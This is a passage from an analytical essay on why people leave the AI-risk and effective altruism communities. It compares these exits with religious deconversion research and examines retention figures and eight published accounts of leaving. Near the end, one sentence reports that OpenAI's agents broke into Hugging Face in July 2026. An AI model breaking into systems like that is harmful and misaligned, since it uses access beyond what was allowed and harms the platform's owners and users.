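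The Bielefeld team also gave questionnaires to 1,067 people who had stayed in the groups. Leavers were more open to new experience than stayers in both countries, and in the United States the gap was very large, at about 1.3 standard deviations. American leavers scored higher than American stayers on two of the six measures of well-being, autonomy and personal growth, and about the same on the other four. German leavers scored lower than German stayers on four of the six, including purpose in life and relations with others. Evidently, not everyone who leaves suffers. But the team questioned people after they had left, so the German leavers may have been unhappy before they left, and the Americans may have become more open because they left.

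"Debarred from paradise", one of Streib's four kinds of leaving story, seems especially relevant to people who join a movement as adults. The people who told this kind of story had become deeply attached to a group that they hoped would heal an early trauma or protect them from loss. When it disappointed them, they withdrew their affection from its leaders and wanted to testify about what had happened. They almost never joined another religious organisation. Someone who moved to Berkeley expecting to find the few people capable of saving the world could be disappointed in much the same way.

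### Becoming an "ex"

*Becoming an Ex* (1988), by the sociologist and former nun Helen Rose Fuchs Ebaugh, draws on interviews with 185 people who had left important roles, including divorced people and former nuns, doctors, police officers, prisoners and alcoholics. Ebaugh found that voluntary exits usually have four stages. People begin to doubt the role, look for alternatives, reach a turning point that leads to a final decision, and then build an identity as someone who used to hold the role.

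The first three stages resemble tension, searching and the turning point in the Lofland–Stark model. The evidence for them has the same weaknesses, because the interviewees were recalling past events and had all left. The interviews therefore omit people who stayed, such as the many doctors who have doubts and consider other careers but never leave medicine.

Ebaugh's model is about leaving roles, so it describes giving up AI risk work or the community better than it describes giving up the belief. A safety researcher could go through all four stages, become a schoolteacher, and still be as frightened of AI as before. The second stage would be easy for her if she could program, because many companies would want to hire her. An organiser who had run events for effective altruists for six years might find fewer employers who understood his work.

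The last stage can take years. *Living Between Two Different Worlds*, a study of people who left demanding religious groups, reports that they felt like immigrants learning a new culture from the beginning. Ebaugh had similarly described leavers as "caught between two worlds".

### What leavers keep

People who leave a role keep some of its habits and expectations. Annie Wright, who applies Ebaugh's work to company founders, says Ebaugh called this a "hangover identity". A former rationalist might still state her confidence as a percentage when a friend asks whether it will rain. Someone who no longer believes AI will end the world might still feel uneasy about paying into a pension.

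Psychologists have looked for something similar in people who leave religion. *Religious residue*, by Van Tongeren, DeWall and colleagues, compared currently, formerly and never religious people in the United States, the Netherlands and Hong Kong. Young (2020) reports in *People who have lost their religion show “residues” of religious past* that in the first of the three studies, with just over 3,000 people, the formerly religious fell between the other two groups in how helpful they said they were and how much they wanted everyone in a group to do well.

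The second study tested behaviour. The researchers let 1,626 people donate part of their payment to Save the Children. The formerly religious gave less than believers but more than people who had never been religious. The researchers also asked for volunteers to complete an extra survey. Among those who agreed, believers offered more time than either of the other groups, and the formerly religious didn't clearly differ from the never religious.

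Young objects that the researchers asked about religion first, which may have reminded current and former believers that they were supposed to be generous. Van Tongeren thinks this is unlikely to matter, because people answered many other questions too.

The third study avoids some of these problems because it followed New Zealand voters from 2009 to 2017. In a given year, people were much more likely to lose their religion and keep volunteering than to lose both. This shows that volunteering can outlast faith, but it is weak evidence that faith had caused the volunteering, because we would expect the same pattern if the two were unrelated.

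Nobody seems to have run such a study on former believers in AI risk. If they keep habits such as giving away a tenth of their income or thinking in probabilities, an observer could easily mistake them for current members.

### Drifting out and breaking away

*Why Do Some Americans Leave Their Religion While Others Stay?* (Alper, Tevington and colleagues, 2025), a Pew Research Center study, reports that 35% of American adults have left the religion of their childhood. Pew asked those who had left to rate 12 possible reasons. Among them, 46% said that no longer believing the religion's teachings was an extremely or very important reason, and 38% said the same of having "just gradually drifted away". Fewer gave that rating to reasons that suggest open conflict with the religion, such as its social and political teachings (34%), scandals involving clergy or other leaders (32%) or its treatment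 of women (26%).

Drifting away and ceasing to believe often go together. Among respondents, 68% called lost belief an at least somewhat important reason for leaving and 64% said the same of drifting, so at least 32% must have cited both. Some of them may have stopped attending first and only later noticed that they no longer believed.

When Alper and colleagues invited people to add other reasons in their own words, 24% wrote about doubt or disbelief and only 2% about drifting. People may find it easier to explain an objection than a slow loss of interest. If so, written accounts will make leaving seem more reasoned than it was.

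Of the people in Pew's data who had changed religion, 46% did so before they were 18 and 85% before they were 30. They were mainly giving up a religion their parents had chosen. Almost nobody grows up in an AI risk community, so Pew's percentages probably don't apply there directly. Someone who chose a worldview at 20 has more reason to defend it than someone taken to church at six, but has also had less time to build a life around it.

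### Belief kept or lost, community kept or left

Leaving the community and losing the belief can each happen without the other, which gives four possible outcomes. The people in this table are invented.

| | Still in the community | Has left the community |
|---|---|---|
| Still believes in AI extinction risk | A researcher in Berkeley who expects catastrophe and shares a house with colleagues | An engineer who cuts his ties after a scandal but still puts the chance of extinction at 20% |
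| No longer believes in it | A group-house resident who now thinks the danger is remote but stays for her friends | A former fellow who decides the argument fails, joins a start-up and stops reading LessWrong |

The former fellow comes closest to Barbour's description of deconversion. The engineer has made what Streib would call a privatising exit. The group-house resident is the hardest to find because she still attends everything. She may also say little about her change of mind if her friends think the world is at stake.

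Work can also change independently of belief and community. The engineer may go on doing safety research at a university, and the group-house resident may keep a job at a safety organisation because she likes it and needs the salary. Since each of the three can change or stay the same, there are eight possible outcomes.

Two kinds of people don't fit the table. One is the effective altruist who joined to fight malaria and left when he had children. He never worried about AI, so he left the community without losing a belief in AI risk. The other is the person whose estimate of the risk from AI falls from 50% to 10%, which is still higher than the median of 5% among AI researchers in the 2023 survey. Whether she has deconverted depends on whether she now thinks her old picture of the future was a mistake and has stopped planning her life around it.

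### Retention in effective altruism

The published retention figures are for effective altruism. In *EA Survey 2018*, Wildeford estimated that about 60% of members were still involved after four or five years. About 1,500 people answered the EA Survey in 2014. In the 2018 survey, 885 respondents said they had joined in 2014 or earlier, which is 59% as many. If the same share of members left each year, 60% remaining after four years would mean an annual loss of about 12%, since 0.88⁴ ≈ 0.6.

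This method compares two totals without tracking individuals. It can overstate retention, because someone who joined in 2013 but first took the survey in 2018 can offset someone who left. It can also understate retention, because active members who stop taking the survey count as having left. Wildeford also tried matching email addresses, and found that 15% of people who gave one in 2015 appeared under the same address in 2018. He trusts that figure less, because people change addresses or leave the question blank.

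Wildeford compared these results with figures from Giving What We Can, whose members pledge to give away 10% of their income. In 2014 it estimated that 5.8% of members stopped donating each year, counting those it could no longer reach. At that rate 74% would remain after five years, but Wildeford thinks the 74% figure is probably too high because it extrapolates from a single year.

In 2020 Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, collected several estimates of how many people leave and made a new one from the guest list of a 2014 weekend retreat. He and his colleagues assessed the 69 people on the list from what they knew about each one, and checked their own records in doubtful cases. They judged that 10 people, or 14%, had dropped out after six years. One of the 24 speakers had dropped out, and none of the 14 staff had.

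The staff figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because a group of 14 would lose nobody about one time in 20 even if each member had a 19% chance of leaving over the six years. Todd also counted people as dropouts only if they had both stopped engaging with the community and stopped doing work that its members generally consider valuable. The engineer who leaves after a scandal but continues his safety research would not count.

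The share of people who leave depends heavily on the definition of leaving. Joey Savoie, whose estimate Todd included, followed 16 acquaintances who were giving half their income to charity or doing something equally demanding. After five years, seven of them (44%) no longer did so. But most of the seven had only cut back to about 10%, so perhaps two of the 16 had left completely.

The Centre for Effective Altruism later checked on 129 people who had attended an online conference in 2020 and said they worked for an effective altruist organisation. About 70% had used at least one of its services in 2021, for example by attending an event or reading its forum while logged in. A member of staff looked up the other 39 and found that six seemed to have left. That gives an annual retention rate of 95.3%, at which about 21% would leave over five years. With only six leavers, though, the true annual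 loss could plausibly be from 2% to 10%, or roughly 10% to 40% over five years. A disillusioned employee who had resigned but still read the forum would also have counted as retained.

| Group | Share lost | Period | Average loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| EA Survey respondents, 2014 | 40% | 4 years | 12% |
| Giving What We Can members | 26% | 5 years (extrapolated) | 5.8% |
| Retreat attendees, 2014 | 14% | 6 years | 2.5% |
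| Speakers at the same retreat | 4% | 6 years | 0.7% |
| Employees at the 2020 conference | 4.7% | 1 year | 4.7% |

People with jobs and friends in the movement seem to leave less often than people who have only filled in a survey, as Lofland and Stark would expect. But organisers choose committed people as speakers, so some of the difference existed before the retreat. Even the highest of these rates is far below the turnover Barker found in the Unification Church, where most recruits left within two years.

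In *Retention in EA*, West guessed from a rough comparison that effective altruism keeps members slightly better than large American religious programmes for high school students or the civil rights movement did, and perhaps slightly worse than vegetarianism does.

### Why organisers think people leave

West, who worked at the Centre for Effective Altruism, also asked roughly 20 people, mostly organisers of local groups, why members leave. Eleven said that people couldn't find a way to contribute. Nine mentioned poor cultural fit, personal conflict or disagreement about causes. Seven mentioned a major life event such as moving or having a child, and five mentioned burnout or mental health. Several added that there is rarely a single reason.

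Disagreement about causes ranked second among the reasons in the 2019 EA Survey, but only one of the organisers mentioned it. The survey's fixed list of answers may have prompted some people to choose disagreement. Organisers may also not hear about it, because someone who has stopped believing in AI risk can avoid an argument by saying they are busy.

Loss of belief was the most common reason Pew's former believers gave for leaving, but it isn't among the main reasons West reports. The two sets of answers aren't comparable, because Pew asked people who had left and West asked people who had stayed. Still, they suggest that a movement shouldn't rely on its organisers to find out whether its arguments still convince people.

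Twelve organisers said people stay because of friends and community, twice as many as mentioned wanting to do good. If the organisers are right, some members may stay long after they have changed their minds.

### After the collapse of FTX

Todd had warned in 2020 that his estimates came from a period without a major scandal. Two years later FTX collapsed, ruining the reputation of effective altruism's best-known donor. Moss and Sleegers, in *FTX Community Response Survey Results*, surveyed 1,312 people in December 2022. The crisis had given 58% of them concerns about the organisations that run the movement and 55% concerns about the community and its norms, but only 25% concerns about the movement's principles or philosophy. 38% said they were less likely to associate with effective altruism.

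These answers show people becoming warier of the community while keeping its ideas. Respondents who prioritised AI and other long-term risks were also less concerned than those who favoured global poverty and mental health. People who left because of FTX may therefore have already been less likely than other members to believe in AI risk.

Rethink Priorities, the research organisation that runs the EA Survey, asked 398 people about their behaviour a year later. Compared with the previous year, 39% were less engaged and 29% more engaged. Since the crisis, 31% had stopped using the name "EA" while still promoting its ideas or projects. Only 5.5% had stopped attending events, 4.3% had stopped working on any of its projects and 2.5% had stopped donating. People who had left completely were unlikely to answer, so the real figures are probably higher. Still, it makes sense that members would give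 up the label most readily, since doing so is easy and leaving a project may mean finding a new job.

The same survey provides a rare check on memory, because Rethink Priorities could match some respondents to their earlier answers. Just after the collapse, these respondents had rated their satisfaction at 7.4 out of 10. A year later, they remembered it as 6.9. They may have been thinking of a later low point, when more details had come out. But if people can misremember their satisfaction by half a point after one year, an account of how someone felt ten years before leaving calls for a good deal of caution.

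Newer surveys measure retention only through respondents' intentions. In the *EA Survey 2022*, 84.1% of respondents expected to still be involved in three years, and 85.9% said so in 2024. Average satisfaction was 7.11 in 2024, close to 7.26 in 2020. Both measures exclude members who had already left, who would have lowered them. Nobody appears to have published a new retention rate for the years since FTX collapsed. The Centre for Effective Altruism's yearly participant counts can't be used to calculate one, because newcomers replace the people who leave.

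### Why retention is not belief

Wildeford's method counts survey responses, Todd's counts involvement and useful work, and the 2021 check counts jobs and use of a website. None of these figures measures how many people stopped believing in AI extinction risk. The people there in 2014 may never have held that belief. *EA Survey 2024* shows that global health and poverty was clearly the top cause in 2015, so many of the 40% who had disappeared by 2018 probably never gave AI much thought.

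An invented example shows how the retention rate could differ from the share of people who still believe. Suppose 100 believers work for effective altruist organisations, and 21 leave over five years. If a third of the leavers also lose the belief, as among Americans who leave organised religion, that makes seven people. Suppose also that one in ten of the 79 who stay quietly stops believing, which adds about eight more. The retention rate would be 79%, but 85 people would still believe, and more than half of those who had stopped believing would still work for the organisations.

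To measure loss of belief, researchers would have to ask the same people about AI risk repeatedly, including those who had left the community. No such study seems to exist. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that the median estimate of the risk among 89 people rose from 50% to 70%, but they were surveyed only twice, before and after a single event. The debate in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* is useful evidence that such beliefs can withstand criticism, but it lasted only eight weeks.

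The Existential Risk Observatory has polled the public since December 2022, asking people to name the three events most likely to cause human extinction within 100 years. Anyone who names AI counts as aware of the risk. Someone who thinks extinction is almost impossible could still name AI, so the polls can't show whether anyone has stopped believing the danger is serious.

The study of religion has a similar gap. Streib (2021), in *Leaving Religion*, called on researchers to concentrate on following people over time.

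For AI risk, part of such a study could start from existing records. Just over 90% of respondents to the EA Survey in 2022 and 2024 logged in or gave an email address, so Rethink Priorities could trace how the same people's priorities changed. But someone may give AI a lower priority because he thinks other funders have it covered or nothing can be done, without thinking extinction any less likely. The survey's organisers would need to ask directly how likely people think extinction is, and put the same question to those who had stopped responding.

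## Published accounts of leaving and how far to trust them

Retention figures give a rough idea of how many people leave effective altruism, but they can't show why. For that, researchers depend mostly on accounts that leavers wrote or gave to an interviewer. In the eight accounts below, three people left effective altruism, two stopped expecting AI to cause human extinction, and three left jobs at Anthropic, MIRI and Leverage Research.

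### Three farewells to effective altruism

E, the former effective altruist whom mathbabe interviewed in 2024, read Peter Singer at school, then forgot about him for a while. At St Andrews, a friend from E's hall of residence urged E to come to a meeting of the effective altruism group. The group's mentoring scheme paired E with another student for a summer of reading, and the two became good friends. They started a branch of One for the World, which asks students to pledge at least 1% of their future income to charities that GiveWell recommends. The organisation hired E soon after graduation to coach students who ran branches elsewhere.

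E worked there for almost two years and gradually lost hope. Some students cancelled their pledges when the money started to leave their accounts. E also came to think that many effective altruists mainly wanted to be paid for discussing philosophy, and objected to senior people who had assistants pick up their laundry so they could spend the hour on AI. E left the job and the community, but still donates 1%, admires GiveWell and gets on well with everyone from work. E knew little about AI safety and had apparently never believed in the danger, so this account doesn't describe losing that belief.

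One reader replied that effective altruists openly explain why they worry about AI, and that Turing Award winners share the worry. Another wrote that E's story was almost exactly their own.

A donor who said goodbye on the Effective Altruism Forum gave similar reasons more gently. The donor had joined for the practical projects, then saw the movement's attention shift to ever larger and less likely effects on the far future. The donor planned to keep giving but to leave the forum and stop identifying as an "effective altruist". An employee of Open Philanthropy suggested following favourite charities and hiding the other topics. A local organiser answered that this wouldn't change where the money went. Another reader downvoted the post because it repeated familiar conclusions without evidence or personal history. The donor has since deactivated the account, which makes that history harder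 to find.

The harshest of the three farewells is *The sad decline of effective altruism* (2026). Its writer found Giving What We Can when it was still a Facebook group, and was among the first to pledge 10% of their income. In the mid-2010s the writer helped run a university group and made close friends there. In 2016 the writer and a co-organiser had a video call with a representative of the Local Effective Altruism Network, which advised such groups. The representative told them to make their fellow students feel that their worth depended on how much they did for the movement. The writer was appalled, and now wants people who miss the early movement to start a new one. The writer mocks fear of AI and doesn't suggest ever having shared it.

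Parts of this account are wrong or exaggerated. The writer says the Zizians murdered six people, but Brennan wrote only that the group was linked to six deaths, and two of the dead were members of the group. The writer also says that effective altruists have largely dropped global poverty. A reader replied that most of the movement's funding still seems to go to global health and animal welfare, and respondents to the 2024 survey rated global health about as highly as AI. The story of the video call deserves more trust because the writer was there and gives a year, and a co-organiser who was also on the call could contradict it.

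### Two people who stopped expecting extinction

The blogger behind Deep Dish announced in 2025 that he was no longer an "AI doomer". He argued that language models don't have goals of their own and that more training is unlikely to give them any. He also drew on the physicist David Deutsch's idea that a mind either can invent and criticise explanations or can't. On this view, a machine with that ability would be a person, and other people could reason with it.

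Hundreds of people replied. In *Highlights From the Comments on AI Doom*, the blogger kept his view of language models but admitted that his argument about the aims of a truly general AI had been confused. Some fellow sceptics had told him that even a very fast mind would have to wait for slow experiments in the physical world. He was unconvinced, because he thought a machine that had read every book could think usefully for a long time before it needed an experiment. He ended up wondering whether he was a doomer again, but with longer timelines.

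Another former believer explained a similar change on the Effective Altruism Forum, in a post criticising *AI 2027*. The writer had read Bostrom's *Superintelligence* when it came out, worried about AI for about a decade, and then changed their mind after reading Deutsch. They recall adopting the old view almost by default, but give philosophical reasons for the new one. Converts often describe their past this way. The description may be accurate, but the writer may also have had better reasons for worrying in 2014 than they now remember. They originally hinted that self-interest and a taste for excitement explain why others worry about AI, but later added notes retracting any suggestion of bad faith, because they had once held the same views sincerely.

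Neither writer reports leaving a community. The Deep Dish blogger was arguing with rationalist readers, and the other posted on effective altruism's main forum.

Both accounts record what someone thought at one moment. The Deep Dish blogger cited a finding by METR, which evaluates AI systems, that AI agents could complete hour-long tasks about half the time, and pointed out that they still struggled to order a burrito. By November 2026, METR's estimate for public models had risen to as much as 27 hours. In *Rethinking AI*, Constantin withdrew her own 2023 post on why she was not a doomer. She no longer believes that machine learning lacks some ingredient of real intelligence, though she says she still doesn't feel worried.

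### Resigning without losing the belief

Jacob Coxon left Anthropic on 8 September 2026. According to The Washington Times (2026), he had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from huge amounts of text. When he left, he wrote that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that executives say so more freely in private than to the press. He left because he held this belief, or at least while he still held it. His published statements don't show whether he ever belonged to the rationalist or effective altruist communities.

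People still at Anthropic supported Coxon's account. According to Fortune (2026), Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science team, put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10% and said Anthropic didn't yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Joe Benton, another safety researcher there, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate" (Fortune, 2026, in a second report).

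Former colleagues rarely confirm a leaver's story so quickly. Coxon's confirmed what people at Anthropic believe, which doesn't make the belief true. Their replies also show that the belief alone can't explain Coxon's resignation, since Hubinger holds it and stayed.

Other researchers had left OpenAI still fearful about AI, including Steven Adler, whose departure Nolan (2025) reported. Nolan also repeats an estimate by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher there, that nearly half the staff who once worked on long-term risks had gone. Kokotajlo later led the team that wrote *AI 2027*.

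### Jessica Taylor on MIRI and CFAR

Jessica Taylor finished a master's degree at Stanford and had job offers from Google and MIRI. She took the lower-paid job at MIRI in 2015 because she thought AI alignment mattered more. She had already worked out several of the ideas in Yudkowsky's Sequences for herself, and she enjoyed the company of people who cared about them.

Taylor's 2021 post, *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR*, describes how the atmosphere changed in 2017. Leaders of both organisations had come to expect human-level AI much sooner. MIRI became secretive and told researchers not to ask one another what they were working on. Taylor doubted that human-level AI was near and wanted to publish a forecast. People discouraged her, arguing that open discussion among rationalists might make AI arrive sooner and endanger the world. Someone told her that if she disagreed, she must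 think she was a better judge of reasoning than Yudkowsky.

Taylor left MIRI and had a serious mental health crisis in the same year. She lost her job and much of her trust in the community's leaders, but she kept many of the friends she had made there and later did research on AI forecasting. She disputed how soon dangerous AI would arrive, but she does not write that she stopped thinking AI could be dangerous.

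She points out that ordinary companies also damage their employees, so calling MIRI a cult would explain little. She also concedes that the two organisations are hard to hold responsible for what happened to people in their wider social circle.

The replies were more about causes than events. Taylor had understood Anna Salamon, a co-founder of CFAR, to say that a critic was doing harm by lowering a colleague's opinion of Yudkowsky, because the community needed to agree on its leaders. Salamon later explained that she had worried about bias, since the critic only ever lowered people's opinions. Scott Alexander put more weight on the influence of a circle of friends who were critical of MIRI, then softened this claim after talking to one of them. Readers can confirm the secrecy without settling the question of causes, because MIRI itself announced in November 2018 that it would keep most of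 its new research private by default.

### Zoe Curzi on Leverage Research

Geoff Anders, a philosopher, founded Leverage Research in 2011 to improve the world by first understanding the human mind. It was not mainly an AI risk group, but it matters here because it shared members and donors with effective altruism and hosted one of the movement's first conferences. Larissa Hesketh-Rowe, who worked there after running the Centre for Effective Altruism, described early Leverage as a small community testing ways to do useful research in young fields. Laurenson writes in *The Inside Story Of Leverage Research 1.0* that most members decided early on that nobody could work on AI safely, and ruled it out.

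Many of the staff lived together in a building in Oakland, California, and tried psychological techniques on one another. By 2018 some of them feared that harmful mental contents could pass between people, and a few called these "demons". Anders broke up most of the organisation in June 2019. Zoe Curzi, a former researcher, published an essay of more than 8,000 words about the organisation in 2021. She wrote that she had spent months in near-constant terror of mental invasion, and that after leaving she took years to trust her own judgement again.

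Good evidence supports the core of her account. Laurenson interviewed several other former staff who describe the same fears. One of them had called a meeting in July 2018 and brought a written list of the techniques' harmful effects. That November, Anders gave a talk about how the research had come to involve "magic", and a recording later went up on Leverage's YouTube channel.

Other details are in dispute. Curzi believed the work had caused at least one person's complete psychological break. Laurenson contacted the person Curzi most likely meant and that person's boss. The person denied it, and the boss remembered them doing their job normally. A colleague from Curzi's own working group said many of her specific claims were the opposite of what happened. Some former staff agreed they had used the word "séance" but thought Curzi had misdescribed the activity. Curzi declined to speak to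 Laurenson.

In the comments on *Zoe Curzi's Experience with Leverage Research*, someone who spent a couple of months at Leverage in 2014 confirmed the 80-hour weeks and the plan to turn members into people like Elon Musk. The commenter had not heard any talk of demons or encountered a non-disclosure agreement. This hardly counts against Curzi's account, because the talk of demons seems to have started several years later.

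Former members could also give conflicting accounts and still be honest. People who had been at Leverage told Brennan that some of its small research groups stayed fairly normal to the end. In other groups, the same people both did harm and suffered it, and no single person was to blame.

Anders ran an inquiry and published the findings in 2022, attributing many of the bad experiences to the difficulty of an intense and unusual project. Two former staff who had taken part told Laurenson that the inquiry "whitewashed" what happened. Anders admitted to Laurenson that he had reasoned much less well during that period.

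Laurenson hired professional fact-checkers, but she is not a detached observer. One of her main sources is a close friend, and she gave a toast at his wedding. She also takes the possibility of spiritual powers seriously. Part of her funding came from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main backer, Jaan Tallinn, had given Leverage its first $100,000. Morris calls her history "friendly" in *Crying Through the Walls*, but he has his own position to defend, having written a book that attacks the ideas behind this milieu.

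After Curzi's essay, Oliver Habryka of Lightcone offered a bounty for information about Leverage. *Incentives and helping people to speak up*, a set of notes apparently by Anders, concedes that objecting to the bounty would look like an attempt to hide something. The notes still raise the concern that the bounty could unduly pressure people who feared Habryka and the rationalists. A reward may persuade a nervous witness to talk, but it also gives people a reason to exaggerate.

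### The accounts against Barbour's four features

The table applies Barbour's four features of deconversion to the eight accounts.

| Person | Doubts the beliefs | Moral criticism | Distress | Leaves the community |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | Doubts far-future causes; apparently never believed in AI risk | Yes | Mild | Yes |
| Donor on the forum | Partly | Yes | Mild | Yes |
| Former student organiser | Yes, but apparently never believed in AI risk | Yes | Grief | Yes |
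| Deep Dish blogger | Yes, then less sure | No | None reported | No |
| Former believer who read Deutsch | Yes | Little | None reported | No |
| Coxon | No | Yes | Fear of AI | Left his employer |
| Taylor | Doubts that AI is near | Yes | Severe | Left her employer, kept friends |
| Curzi | Doubts the group's methods | Yes | Severe | Yes |

Moral criticism is the most common feature and appears clearly in six of the eight accounts. Those who made it mostly objected to how members treated one another, what the movement spent its effort on, or what a company was risking. None of the accounts describes someone who both stopped believing in AI extinction risk and left the community, so none is a full deconversion from AI risk in Barbour's sense.

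Some people may well have stopped believing in the danger and drifted away without saying so, since they had little reason to announce it on a forum they no longer read. The two people who did announce it were still talking to believers, which is probably why they wrote. Eight accounts that differ this much can't show how common each kind of exit is.

Several features of religious deconversion are missing from these eight accounts. Nobody lost a god they had prayed to or the hope of heaven, and nobody feared hell. None of the eight describes growing up in the worldview, so they did not have to tell their parents they had rejected the family's faith. Taylor came closest to fearing sin when people told her that writing openly about AI might endanger the world. Curzi did pray, to rid herself of demons, but she learned to fear them in the group that had least to do with AI.

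Two of the three people who left effective altruism say they still give to charity, much as people who leave a religion often keep some of its habits. The third still writes about an obligation to the world's poorest people.

### Defectors, whistle-blowers and apostates

The sociologist David Bromley described three exit roles in a 1998 book he edited, *The Politics of Religious Apostasy*. A defector agrees the terms of leaving with the organisation and goes without a public fight, like a priest whose church releases him from his vows. A whistle-blower takes evidence about particular practices to an outside body that can punish the organisation, such as a regulator. An apostate changes sides completely and joins the organisation's opponents. Bromley uses "apostate" to describe whom the leaver has joined, though in ordinary speech the word is usually an insult.

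In Bromley's account, the role a person takes on leaving depends largely on the organisation's standing. A respected church has few organised enemies and can handle most complaints itself, so its unhappy members tend to become defectors. A company has competitors and regulators, who will listen to a whistle-blower. If much of society already thinks a group is dangerous, its opponents will welcome former members and want to hear how the group captured an innocent person who then escaped.

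E and the donor left like defectors, except that effective altruism has no authority that could release them, and they just stopped taking part. Coxon fits the whistle-blower role only loosely, because he addressed the public and described what a whole industry believes, without accusing Anthropic of breaking a particular rule. OpenAI whistle-blowers fitted the role better in July 2024, when they asked the US Securities and Exchange Commission to investigate agreements that they said discouraged staff from reporting concerns to regulators.

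Émile Torres, a philosopher, comes closest to Bromley's apostate. Torres supported longtermism and wrote books on existential risk before calling longtermism a dangerous secular creed in a 2021 essay for Aeon. Torres later worked with Timnit Gebru, an AI researcher and prominent critic of the movement, on a paper tracing the ambition to build general AI to eugenics. Defenders of effective altruism reply that Torres quotes its philosophers out of context and attributes to them conclusions they reject. Torres's alliance with Gebru fits Bromley's definition whether or not Torres's criticisms are fair.

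E's interview slightly resembles a captivity story, since E says the movement indoctrinates students. But E also describes getting involved through friends and out of enthusiasm, and thinks some people in the movement are there for good reasons. An apostate in Bromley's sense would find that harder to say in front of new allies.

### Whether to believe former members

Bryan Wilson, an Oxford sociologist of religion, argued in a 1994 essay that neither scholars nor courts should readily accept an apostate as a reliable witness. An apostate has to explain both why he joined and why he left, and the easiest way is to claim that the group deceived him. This suspicion is reasonable, but a Scientology publisher issued the essay, which also bears on how far to trust Wilson's account.

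The psychologist Benjamin Beit-Hallahmi thought scholars had been far too suspicious of former members and far too trusting of the groups. The Peoples Temple is the clearest case supporting his view. Deborah Layton escaped from its settlement in Guyana and swore in June 1978 that its leader was rehearsing a mass suicide. More than 900 people died that November.

In a 1996 paper, Benjamin Zablocki, a sociologist who had studied communes for years, compared what members and former members said about their religious communities. The two groups' accounts were about equally consistent over time and agreed about equally well with other people's. If he was right, researchers have no good reason to trust members more than former members, though both could still be wrong about the same things.

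How people left seems to affect what they say. Stuart Wright interviewed 45 people who had voluntarily left three controversial religious groups, and reported in 1984 that two-thirds felt wiser for the experience. Only 9% said the group had duped or brainwashed them. Trudy Solomon's 1981 survey of 100 former members of the Unification Church found more hostility among people who had been through deprogramming or had more contact with anti-cult organisations. James Lewis found much the same in 1986 among about 150 former members of various groups.

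These studies show that the angriest former members are not typical. The studies are weaker evidence that meeting critics makes people angry, because the people a group has hurt most have the most reason to look for its critics. Families may also have hired deprogrammers mainly when a group seemed especially harmful. And someone who learns from a support group to call an old experience abusive may be seeing it accurately for the first time.

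Other people's stories and questions influenced at least two of the eight accounts. Taylor wrote hers days after reading Curzi's, used it as an outline and said it helped prompt her memory. She may therefore have favored events that matched Curzi's. But she could not have got the rule against discussing projects from an essay about Leverage, and MIRI's later announcement makes her report of the rule more credible.

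E's interviewer was already a critic. She suggested that effective altruists were, perhaps unknowingly, helping Silicon Valley distract politicians from AI's present harms, and E agreed at once despite knowing little about AI policy. That part of the interview is poor evidence about the movement. But E had used the word "cult" when they first met, so E's general hostility didn't all come from the interviewer's questions.

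Some people who leave are also under pressure to keep quiet. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise the company, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Taylor writes that she kept quiet for years because she feared the response. Leavers who say nothing were therefore not necessarily content.

### The people who stayed

Accounts of coming to believe in AI risk deserve the same suspicion. *The Education of a Doomer* (Borretti, 2026) goes through economics, alignment and other topics in turn, explaining what Borretti used to think about each and why he changed his mind. The two people who stopped believing explained themselves in much the same way. Such posts present a change of mind as a series of arguments, probably because their readers want arguments, and a friend's influence or a frightening week at work has no obvious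 place in them.

*The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones* (2026) reveals more about the difference between accepting an argument and feeling its force. Its writer had read LessWrong for years and found Yudkowsky's case for doom intellectually convincing in 2022, but did little about it. Becoming more involved in effective altruism and AI safety then led the writer to a milder view. Extinction began to feel like a real possibility only after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. If a survey had asked the writer what had been most influential, the answer would have been different in 2023 than in 2026.

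Surveys of members also leave out most of the people who could contradict the results. Rose calls Open Philanthropy's 2020 survey "primarily data about success stories" and expects it to reveal less about what repels people. Suppose 200 people attended a workshop and 120 of them stayed in the field. If 90% of those who stayed thought the workshop helped them, but only 30% of those who left did, a survey of those who stayed would show 90%, while the figure for all attendees would be 66%.

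Even this friendly sample contained some complaints. Respondents named rationalist organisations and writings more often than others as ones they disliked or that had affected them badly. Some of the same organisations also received a lot of credit. Since these respondents had stayed, people who left because of bad experiences with rationalist groups would probably have been more negative.

### What corroboration would look like

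Researchers could start by separating events from explanations. A claim such as "My employer told us not to discuss our projects" can be confirmed through colleagues, emails and official announcements. For a judgement such as "I left because the movement had lost its soul", researchers can check only whether the person was saying similar things at the time.

Some claims are quick to check. E guessed that at least 80% of effective altruists were straight white men, but in the movement's 2020 survey only about 71% of respondents were men, including men of every race and sexual orientation. The error suggests that E's observations at work are more trustworthy than E's estimates about the whole movement, though it doesn't show that E was dishonest or that the imbalance was imaginary.

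Changes of belief are unusually easy to check in the AI risk communities because so many members write online. A researcher could compare a former member's account of leaving with the forecasts and comments they wrote before they left. If someone now says he had doubts in 2019, his posts from that year may show whether he voiced them, though people also hide doubts from friends and employers.

The best evidence about events inside an organisation would come from several people who worked there at the same time and gave separate accounts before reading one another's. The organisation should have a chance to answer specific claims, and someone without friends on either side should run the inquiry. Laurenson did some of this when she traced the person Curzi's essay seemed to describe. Anders's inquiry could not be independent because his own conduct was part of what needed examining.

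Researchers would also need a list of everyone who had been there, rather than rely on volunteers. Barker had such a list for the Unification Church in Britain. A similar list is possible here, at least for small organisations. In the discussion of Curzi's essay, a former CFAR employee listed from memory six people who worked there full-time in October 2015, and nine who worked there in some capacity in October 2018. Only two names are on both lists. An interviewer could ask all six people on the 2015 list the same questions, including the two who stayed.

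A University of Toronto team that includes the student researcher Raina Rusconi has interviewed dozens of effective altruists, including staff at major organisations, about their priorities and careers. Rusconi also invited someone who had written about feeling disconnected from the movement. If the team keeps in touch with its interviewees, it can compare the earlier answers of any who leave with what they say afterwards.

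## Whether explaining a belief by conversion counts against it

Sociologists can explain how someone came to fear AI without deciding whether AI is dangerous. Critics of the AI risk communities often go further and treat such an explanation as a reason to dismiss the fear. This is a debunking argument, which *When and Why People Deem Explanations “Debunking”* defines as one that challenges a belief by appealing to how it formed, instead of presenting evidence against it. For AI risk, the argument has three premises:

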